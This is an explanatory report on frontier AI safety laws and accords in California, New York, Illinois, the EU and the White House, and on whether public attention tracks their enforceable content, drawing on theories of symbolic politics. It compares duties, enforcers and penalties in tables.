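# Does public attention to AI safety regulation follow what the rules enforce?

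## AI safety rules and how the public meets them

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official commitments that aim to keep the most capable AI systems from doing serious harm. It deals mainly with frontier models, the largest general-purpose systems of their day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. For example, SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, aimed to prevent mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause over $500 million in damage, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Governments also regulate AI for other reasons, such as deepfakes and online privacy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but he noted in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous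 thirty days.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states are regulating AI without one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some of the resulting rules carry penalties, while others are public promises by companies or officials. The kind of rule politicians have reason to write depends a good deal on whether voters and news media respond to that difference.

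### The main kinds of rule

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases certain AI systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested this to a United States Senate subcommittee in May 2023, a few months after his company's chatbot ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. He said the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems. Senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at the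 hearing, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for uses that pose the greatest risk to people.

Rules about compute, the computing power used to train a model, can either cap it or set a threshold that decides which developers have duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, sets a threshold. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. SB 1047 combined computing power with price, applying to models that cost over $100 million to train or that someone had altered for over $10 million. Its drafters added the price because computing gets cheaper, so a threshold in operations alone would in time catch small firms.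 Newsom objected to the whole approach because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous as a large one.

A compute limit is a cap on the computing power that anyone may use for training. The idea appears in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter quoted, and agreed with, an OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point have to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The letter itself demanded that all laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and liability,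 and so briefly covered most of the measures proposed later.

Safety testing means looking for dangerous abilities in a model before its release. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4, partly through red teaming, in which outside experts try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI did this voluntarily, and a testing rule would make it mandatory. In an outside audit, an independent firm checks whether the developer follows its own safety procedures. SB 1047 would have required one every year. How much an audit achieves depends largely on who picks the auditor and what standard the auditor applies, and a rule can require an audit without specifying either.

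Other rules work through disclosure. California's SB 53, a later and lighter law than SB 1047, requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites describing how they have incorporated national and international standards and industry best practices. It also creates a way for companies and the public to report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) summarizes both provisions. Lawmakers tend to put the two in the same bill because outsiders can learn from a published plan what a company says it will do, and officials can learn from incident reports what went wrong.

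Liability rules determine who is legally responsible for a harm. They let developers choose their own precautions but make them pay if those precautions fail. An earlier draft of California's SB 1047 let the state's attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had happened. The final text allowed a suit only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Brookings judged that this change greatly reduced the bill's protective power.

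Members of Congress have since proposed more drastic powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, describes a clause in the FRONTIER Act that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

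Any of these kinds of rule can exist with or without legal force. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies monitor their models, keep an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Its text covers both testing and auditing, but it is not a law, and it names neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

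### From the pause letter to the midterms

The main events run as follows.

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which has since gathered 31,810 signatures.
- 16 May 2023: Altman put the licensing idea to the Senate subcommittee.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".
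- 1 July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote that Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* recounts from the Democratic side.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, one of several attempts at preemption (federal action to override state rules) that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) goes through.
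- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which made New York the second state after California with a comprehensive law on frontier models, by the count in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
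- During 2026: AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, enabled a number of cyber breaches, and Crowell & Moring expect the next Congress to focus on cybersecurity partly for that reason.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read the results as something of a mandate to act on AI.

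Someone who followed AI safety regulation from a distance would have seen a dozen or so announcements about making AI safer, only a few of which put a legal duty on anyone.

### A question, a story, an advertisement

Few people read bills, and most learn about a rule from a survey question, a news story or a campaign message, each of which shortens it differently.

Survey respondents answer on the spot, using wording the researcher chose, and this works well enough for things they can picture. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports a survey of 1,000 American adults that its writers conducted in August 2026. It found that 65% opposed building data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, in their own communities. Hardly anyone needs to be told what it means to have a big building nearby. A question about a safety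 rule usually has to explain the rule first, and for many respondents that explanation will be all they know of it. If the explanation leaves out the fine, their answers cannot depend on it, so high approval for "safety testing" is compatible with almost any view about penalties.

News stories have more room, and some use it to explain how a rule would be enforced. On the day of the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) gave the duty, the checker and the consequence in one early sentence: developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. A reader could hardly tell from that sentence that an earlier draft had been stronger. In coverage of the 2026 accord, what readers learned could depend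 on how far they read. The headline of Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, puts "constitution" in quotation marks, but someone who read only that would still have thought the accord was a founding document. They would have had to read the next line, which reduces the terms to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", to learn that the companies were to supervise themselves.

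Campaign messages are shorter still, and the people who pay for them want a particular result. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 against heavy spending by super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. In one early advertisement, his opponents argued that laws like the RAISE Act would make a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. That line is about how many governments make rules and doesn't tell voters what the RAISE Act requires. The same news report describes the requirements in half a sentence: companies must report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards.

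Even people with a professional interest in SB 1047 got its text wrong. Critics said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could end in catastrophe, but the draft asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, spread the idea that programmers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill did have a perjury clause, but perjury in California requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Brookings collected these cases in a commentary published two days before the veto. The commentary leans towards the bill, but it concedes that the wording was unclear in one of its four examples, the duty to be able to shut a model down. It also traces some amendments to the misreadings. Legislators removed the perjury clause and replaced "reasonable assurance"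 with "reasonable care", so a wrong description of the bill probably helped to change what it would have enforced.

### Support, salience and coverage

Public attention to AI safety may mean support, salience or news coverage. Support is the share of people who approve of a policy when asked about it. Salience is how much the issue matters to a person compared with other issues. News coverage is how much the media report on a rule and which parts they mention, and it depends on editors and events as much as on readers.

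People can strongly oppose something and still consider other issues more important. In a Marquette poll before the 2026 midterms, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. How important an issue appears also depends on the question asked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters nationally but not the most crucial issue. Neither result measures opinion on AI safety rules, since people can dislike a data center for its noise or water use and have no opinion on audits.

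The enforceable content of a rule specifies who must do what, who checks, and what penalty follows a breach. Attention tracks a rule if support, salience or coverage changes when that content changes. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the version she signed in March as a substantial overhaul that closely follows California's law. The Act kept its name, but New Yorkers who cared about the duties had a reason to look again in March, while those who wanted the state to do something about AI had already got that in December. SB 53 and the White House accord can also be compared, because both promise checks on frontier developers but only SB 53 has a civil penalty behind it. Support, salience and coverage need not change together. People might approve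 more of a rule with fines when a pollster describes the fines, yet neither read about them in the news nor vote differently because of them.

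## Symbolic and material politics

Political scientists were debating whether the public responds to rules or to announcements before anyone proposed regulating AI. Murray Edelman, who studied how American governments regulated radio stations, power companies and big business, made the best-known argument that the public responds to announcements. His *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) argued that regulation often calms the public without giving it what the law promised. If that holds for AI, an accord without penalties could satisfy voters about as well as a law with penalties.

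His earlier article, *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), had already drawn the central distinction between wanting resources from a policy, meaning goods or freedom to act, and wanting a symbol that a threat is under control. Edelman set out to explain quiescence, the absence of visible protest, and preferred that word to "apathy" because nobody can observe a state of mind. A group may stay quiet about a policy because it doesn't care, sees no prospect of change, or is satisfied. Edelman's theory is about satisfaction, so testing it requires ruling out indifference and resignation.

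### Edelman's argument

Edelman starts from the premise that most people know regulation only through brief symbols, such as a law's name and stated purpose. Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), a post by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes the passage in which Edelman attributes "distorted, stereotyped, inexact information" to large, unorganized groups. Edelman's *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) also gives a more forgiving explanation, which is that the costs of many policies are hidden and hard to calculate, while the benefits officials claim for them are easy to understand. For example, a low tax rate for oil producers makes other taxpayers pay more, and few of them could work out how much, but anyone can understand the claim that the country needs oil.

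Lawmakers write titles with such readers in mind. In *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022) describe how Congress has used the names of laws as political messages over fifty years. Some are acronyms, like the USA PATRIOT Act, and others commemorate victims, like Megan's Law. The three scholars think such titles can be clever or moving but give little useful insight. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is named in the same way.

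Edelman's next premise is that a law's passage and stated purpose reassure people. If a private electricity company raised its rates every year or two without government supervision, he argued, customers would protest and demand public ownership or tight regulation. When a public commission approves the same increases, few of them protest. He thought reassurance works best where many people are anxious and a policy's effects are ambiguous, because people then want to believe that the government is protecting them and have little evidence to the contrary. Officials can offer this reassurance sincerely, and he thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them.

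Organized interests are small groups with precise information and specific goals. A farm corporation that receives several hundred thousand dollars in price support knows exactly how much the policy adds to its profits, so it has a reason to keep watching the program after everyone else has stopped.

Together, these premises imply that public attention lapses while officials settle the details, and that the people still watching have money at stake. Econlib also quotes Edelman's claim that the less a provision affects who gets what, the more widely it is publicized. He also thought that a reassuring law could leave the public worse off than no law, because organized groups can take more when people believe that someone is restraining them.

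Antitrust law, which is supposed to stop firms from restraining competition, was one of Edelman's main examples. Hofstadter's *What Happened to the Antitrust Movement?* recalls how easy it was to mock Theodore Roosevelt's reputation as a trust-buster. Big business consolidated quickly between 1898 and 1904, Roosevelt rarely prosecuted, and the Antitrust Division took on the giant corporations with five lawyers and four stenographers. Edelman found something similar in broadcasting. He wrote that the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio stations, was most emphatic about public service when it let owners concentrate their control of an area.

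By 1973 he had extended the argument to pollution and civil rights. Laws against air and water pollution gave worried people a sense of victory, though it was usually far from clear that the laws came with the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters. New civil rights laws reassured affluent liberals, whose own rights were fairly safe, but police and courts could still ignore the laws.

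### Where the argument is weak

The civil rights case also limits the theory. Edelman recognized that a statute gave no comfort to a Black man whom the police had beaten after a false arrest. When a policy affects people directly and visibly, they judge it by what they see. Residents who ask for a traffic light, for example, know whether they got one. His theory therefore applies only where a policy's effects are hard to observe. The effects of a rule against rare AI disasters are very hard to observe, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether the rule prevented one or none was going to happen.

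A more serious difficulty is that organized interests often fight measures that the theory treats as harmless. Kling applied Edelman's theory to Elizabeth Warren, who in 2010 had a leading role in a new federal agency for consumer finance. He expected the banks to do better with her in place than before. One Econlib reader asked why, in that case, the banks were fighting her. Another answered that they might only be pretending to. That answer makes the theory impossible to refute, because both industry opposition and its absence would confirm it. If that answer is set aside, the objection also applies to AI. The heavy super PAC spending against Alex Bores suggests that the people who paid for the advertisements saw the RAISE Act as more than a symbol.

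Close attention to the details doesn't guarantee success either. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), a study of 98 randomly selected national policy issues and more than 1,200 organized interests, notes that earlier research was inconclusive, finding that resources sometimes bought influence and sometimes didn't. Edelman's claim that the public stops paying attention could be right even if the companies that keep paying attention often lose.

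Symbols can also help enforcement later. The lawyer Thurman Arnold, whose *The Folklore of Capitalism* Edelman cited, thought of the antitrust laws largely as ritual, and later enforced them. Samuels, in *Legal Realism and the Burden of Symbolism*, describes Arnold as quite comfortable using symbols to affect behavior, including in his antitrust work. A law that mainly reassures people when it passes may still allow a determined official to prosecute cases decades later. Whether it does depends on its text, which is a reason to examine enforceable content separately from public reaction.

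### Position-taking, doomed bills and easy issues

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) considers symbols from the politician's side. Mayhew used "position-taking" to mean a politician's public stand on an issue, which voters may reward or punish whether or not it changes policy. Edelman studied how official acts affect the public's state of mind, especially how they calm people, but politicians often take positions to stir people up. Position-taking can also be part of serious lawmaking, since a legislator who writes a law with heavy fines is taking a position too.

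In research on Congress, "symbolic legislation" usually means bills that cannot pass. *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron 2021) gives the example of Rob Woodall, a Georgia Republican who in every Congress from 2011 to 2020 introduced a bill to abolish the federal income tax. The bill never advanced, and Woodall faced no serious primary challenger after his first election. Edelman's examples, by contrast, were laws that did pass, and his argument depends on their passage.

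Their explanation is a game between a legislator and a voter who dislikes an existing policy. The legislator may be a zealot, who shares the voter's dislike, or a slacker, who mainly wants to stay in office. Writing a hopeless bill takes time and effort, so under some conditions only the zealot will find it worthwhile. The bill is then believable evidence of what the legislator cares about, provided the voter notices it. Suppose an attentive voter has a 60% chance of re-electing a legislator who wrote the bill and a 40% chance of re-electing one who didn't. The bill adds 20 percentage points to the chance of re-election if the voter is certain to notice it, but only 5 if the chance of noticing is one in four. So position-taking also requires some public attention, but the voter only has to know that the bill exists, not what it would enforce.

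Gibbs and colleagues then examined 1,007 bills introduced between 2007 and 2016 and concluded that most had no realistic chance of passing. Members wrote more such bills on topics that mattered in their districts, as the model implies. The model also implies that members write more of them when a real opportunity to change the policy is approaching, but the researchers found no significant increase.

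LegBranch's *Honest messengers* compares congressional votes under Presidents Obama and Eisenhower on bills that could become law with votes on bills that had no chance. Including the votes on hopeless bills hardly changed where members appeared to stand. A vote on a bill that can't become law therefore gives a fairly accurate idea of how a politician would vote if it counted, so it would be a mistake to conclude that these voters are being fooled. Such a vote can't show, however, whether the politician is any good at getting laws passed.

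Edward Carmines and James Stimson also distinguished easy issues from hard ones in *The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (1980). An easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy rather than the means, and has long been on the political agenda. People can answer it from gut feeling. Their example was racial desegregation, which shows that an easy issue can still have enormous material consequences. Their example of a hard issue was how to get out of the Vietnam War, which demanded some knowledge of the options. AI safety is a mixture by these criteria. "Should powerful AI be safe?" is easy in its wording, though the subject is new, while "who should pick the auditor?" is very hard.

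### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien gave the main rival account in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He proposed that people's demand for more policy depends on the gap between what they want and what they already have:

R = P* − P

Here R is the demand for more policy, P* is the amount people prefer and P is the amount in force. When the government does more, the gap between P* and P narrows and demand falls, much as a heater switches off once the room is warm. If the government goes past what people prefer, R becomes negative and they want less. Wlezien tested the idea on American attitudes to public spending, using survey answers on whether the government spends too much or too little and budget records of what it spends.

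An example with AI rules illustrates the equation. Suppose that, on a scale of regulatory strictness from 0 to 100, voters want 70 and current policy is at 30, so demand for stricter rules is 40. A law with real penalties then raises policy to 60, and demand falls to 10. A few months later, the legislature amends the law and policy drops to 45. If demand tracks policy, it should rise back to 25, and opinion polls should show the increase.

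Suppose, though, that hardly anyone hears of the amendment. Voters still believe that policy stands at 60, so their demand stays at 10 although the real gap is 25. Similarly, if an empty accord leaves policy at 30 but voters believe it raised policy to 60, demand falls from 40 to 10 with no change in the rules. The thermostat works only if people's idea of P changes when P does. They don't need to read statutes for that, but they do need to learn the general direction of the change, for example from news or from politicians they trust.

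If a state passes a strict AI law and public demand for AI regulation then falls, Wlezien can explain the drop as satisfaction with the new policy, and Edelman can explain it as satisfaction with the symbol. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a case where a law is announced as strengthening regulation but its content weakens it, or the reverse.

P* can also change while the law stays the same. An accident that raises it from 70 to 90 adds 20 to demand. Politicians may also change it. Edelman objected to the idea of public policy as a response to what people want, because governments help to create those wants. Broockman and Butler provide some experimental evidence that politicians can do this in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* In their field experiments, state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue, and the letters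 shifted opinion towards the legislator's. So when demand drops after a governor weakens a bill, people may have lost track of the law, or the governor may have persuaded them to want a weaker one. Strictness is also harder to measure than spending, since an AI law has no budget total to use as a measure of P.

### Testing whether symbols work

*Worth a Try?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests whether American voters reward legislators for bills that cannot become law. Voters might like the effort, think less of a legislator who fails, or not care. In a survey experiment, voters who shared the legislator's party and position on the issue strongly rewarded the legislator for such a bill. Data on how real legislators behave showed the same pattern.

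The effect was stronger among the voters most likely to follow such news in real life. That supports Mayhew but fits Edelman less well, because here attentive voters reward the gesture, and they may know that the bill will fail. However, the result depended on voters agreeing with the bill, so it gives no reason to think that a doomed bill wins over people who oppose it.

Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer (2026), in *More than Symbols*, asked whether symbolic acts could make people in France more willing to accept costly climate policy. They define a symbolic policy as one that sends a meaningful message but has little material impact. In their first survey, 2,010 respondents rated two fictitious government announcements of costly measures: a cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, and a ban on domestic flights wherever a train took less than five hours. For each measure,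 a randomly chosen control group read only about the measure. Other respondents also read that ministers would have to take trains instead of planes within France, or that the government would restrict private jets.

Adding the rule for ministers raised agreement with the speed-limit announcement by 19.8% of the distance between "totally disagree" and "totally agree", and adding the jet restriction raised it by 16.5%. The effects on agreement with the flight ban were smaller, at 7% and 3.5%. Interviews with 63 people suggested that these additions mattered because some of them cared whether powerful people were doing their part. One small-town mayor said that the rich had to change their behavior even if their flights made up only 0.5% of emissions, because the amount was not the problem.

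A later experiment with 3,300 respondents tested the two measures separately and together. When the rule that ministers travel by train was presented alone, 92% approved of it. Pairing it with the lower speed limit raised agreement by 16.5% of the scale compared with the speed limit alone, and telling people that ministers would not have to change their travel lowered agreement by 7.9%. The team also tested a carbon tax, the measure that had set off the Yellow Vests protests in 2018. Adding an annual parliamentary debate on a citizens' proposal raised support for the tax announcement by 10.1%, though parliament would not have to act on the proposal.

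Tallent and colleagues conclude that symbolic measures can help substantive ones. Their data support this less firmly than the headline figures suggest, because respondents rated each announcement as a whole. Someone who loved the idea of ministers on trains but hated the speed limit might give the package a middling score. On the scale used above, the rule for ministers alone scored 41.3% higher than the speed limit alone, so a simple average of the two would be about 20.7%, and the package reached 16.5%. The 7.9% drop is better evidence that the symbol changed how people saw the speed limit itself, but it didn't recur with the carbon tax, where explicitly ruling out the citizens' debate slightly increased support.

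Respondents also wrongly rated the symbolic policies as more effective at cutting emissions than the costly ones. Tallent and colleagues suspect that people wanted to believe in the measures they liked, which is close to what Edelman would have expected. The citizens' debate might not have surprised him either, since Edelman (1975) argued in *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* that people become quiescent when they see dealings with the authorities as joint participation. But the French respondents also cared somewhat about substance. Support for the citizens' debate was 44.7% above support for the carbon tax when the debate appeared alone, and 38.6% above it when the announcement added that there would be no carbon tax. The debate was less popular when people were told that the costly part was missing, even though most of them would rather not have paid for it.

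### What the theories predict for AI rules

The French definition of "symbolic" does not fit AI regulation well. A rule that makes ministers take the train is binding, and it counts as symbolic only because so few people have to obey it. A frontier AI law with large fines would also bind only a handful of companies and impose no direct requirements on ordinary voters. It could therefore have strong enforceable content and still look to the public much like the French rule, as a sign that the powerful must do their part.

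Edelman and Wlezien disagree most clearly about cases in which the publicity and the legal content differ.

| Event | If Edelman is right | If the thermostat works |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sign a voluntary accord with wide publicity | Concern falls | Demand for regulation hardly changes |
| A state passes a law with penalties | Concern falls | Demand falls |
| The state later weakens the law but keeps its name | The public hardly reacts; companies watch closely | Demand rises again |
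| The state adds penalties to an existing law | The public hardly reacts; companies object | Demand falls further |

The thermostat column assumes that voters' preferred level of regulation stays the same and that they learn of any amendment. If they never hear about it, the two columns match.

Mayhew's account instead concerns whether politicians gain. If he is right, a candidate can win votes by sponsoring an AI safety bill that fails, and the size of the fine should matter little unless an opponent makes an issue of it. The results of *Worth a Try?* suggest the reward would come mainly from voters who already agree.

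Symbolic accords like the one that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 may also affect support for any binding law that might follow. The evidence suggests that the effect depends on who makes the gesture. Tallent and colleagues found that official rules aimed at elites made people more willing to accept costly policy. They contrast this with Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), who showed that mild voluntary commitments by firms can weaken support for regulation. The White House accord has a president's signature but rests on the companies' own promises, which makes it more like the commitments that weakened support.

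Polls about AI that describe a rule's penalties can't settle whether Edelman is right, because his claim is about what happens when nobody tells people what the penalties are. The fairest test is a rule whose penalties change after the signing ceremony while its name and stated purpose stay the same.

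## What makes an AI rule enforceable

Researchers need to know a law's penalties before they can test whether people notice changes to them, and with AI laws that takes some care. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis, so a summary based on the earlier draft would overstate the fine tenfold.

### Six tests

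Six questions bring out the enforceable content of a rule, including two about matters that can leave a penalty unused:

1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. How definite is the duty?
3. Who checks?
4. What is the penalty?
5. Who may bring a case?
6. When does the rule take effect?

Definiteness is the hardest of these to judge. If a company has 72 hours to report an incident, it is easy to check whether it did. If it must keep "robust" controls, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it has. Governor Hochul saw this kind of problem in the RAISE Act, which she signed in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A vague duty isn't always weak, though. Courts have long decided whether drivers and doctors took reasonable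 care, and a company that is unsure what a rule requires may be more cautious than it needs to be. But a government will find it harder to prove that a company broke a vague rule.

The power to check whether a company follows a rule is separate from the power to sue it for a violation. An agency might read every report a company files but have no right to sue, while an attorney general who can sue might never learn of the violation. If only one official can sue, enforcement depends on that official's budget and priorities.

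Passing all six tests doesn't make a rule good. For example, a law could impose large fines on companies that fail to file an unnecessary form.

### The six texts side by side

This report uses the version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) dates to 3 September 2024. SB 315 is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed in early July 2026. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers many kinds of AI, but only its chapter on general-purpose models is relevant here. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The chapter sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

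| Text | Whom it binds | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Who may bring a case | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Reasonable care against critical harm; shutdown ability; incident reports in 72 hours | Yearly outside auditor; Attorney General | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Attorney General | Never |
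| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; incident reports in 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | Attorney General; whistleblowers, over retaliation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; incident reports in 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General; the new office, for some provisions | January 2027 |
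| SB 315 | As in California | Framework, yearly audit, incident reports in 72 hours | Outside auditor; state emergency agency; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General only | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for systemic risk | Documentation; for systemic risk, also testing, mitigation and incident reports | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
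| White House accord | Six companies that signed | "Robust" controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | The companies and their auditors | None | Nobody, under the accord itself | Signed September 2026 |

The three state laws bind nearly the same companies. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model, and a large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. The firm thinks the laws cover practically every major frontier developer in the world, because each law applies to models that people in the state can use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

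A revenue threshold leaves a gap. Suppose a new laboratory with $50 million in revenue spends $200 million of its investors' money on training a very capable model. SB 1047 would have applied to that laboratory in full, because the bill's threshold was based on training cost. Under SB 53, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue has lighter duties, chiefly a less demanding transparency report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In the EU, the laboratory's revenue would not affect which duties it had. The White House accord has a larger gap, since it doesn't apply to companies that didn't sign it. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

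SB 53 is unusual on definiteness because it has each large developer write its own safety framework, then fines the developer for not following it. It also fines developers for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement or failing to report an incident (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Because a company's own promises become legal duties, it has a reason to promise little. Its framework must still address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

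SB 1047 would have required more of developers than SB 53, and at an earlier stage. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, as the bill was titled, would have required a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before training began. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the later law as focused on deployment. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, explains how to meet these requirements in practice.

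The accord contains both vague and fairly definite duties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text at the greatest length. The promise to "implement robust internal controls" is vague, but the promise to designate an independent committee of the board is fairly definite, and an outsider could find out whether a company had kept it. The companies also agreed to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Taken literally, that promise is demanding, because any hack would break it.

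Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a first, with no equivalent in the California or New York laws. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must come out within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. California's SB 1047 would also have required a yearly audit, and would have given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol. Under SB 53, the state mostly reads what companies send it. Developers give the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

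According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, gets a new oversight office with the power to write rules under the act. The office could therefore tighten or loosen the duties later without a vote in the legislature. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and companies that build products on the model can complain to it.

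Under most of these rules, it is up to a state attorney general to sue. In New York, the new office enforces some provisions against large developers and the Attorney General enforces others, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and members of the public have no right to sue. California makes an exception for employees who face retaliation for reporting a danger, who can bring their own case under SB 53, according to the law firm Steptoe. DLA Piper (2026) compares the three laws and notes that Illinois copied California's protection for whistleblowers, while New York's Act has none. It also notes that Illinois generally took the stricter version where California and New York differed.

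Illinois's strict rules will take effect in stages, however. Developers must file disclosure statements and respect whistleblowers' rights from January 2027, but they won't need a framework or an audit until a year later. In the EU, companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the penalties amount to

For a firm with $40 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum penalty is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.0025% of the firm's turnover, which is the same share as $2 for a person who earns $80,000 a year.

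SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. According to Pillsbury, the maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A firm that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could therefore have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

| Rule | Most the firm could pay | Share of turnover |
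|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 0.75% |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 0.25% |
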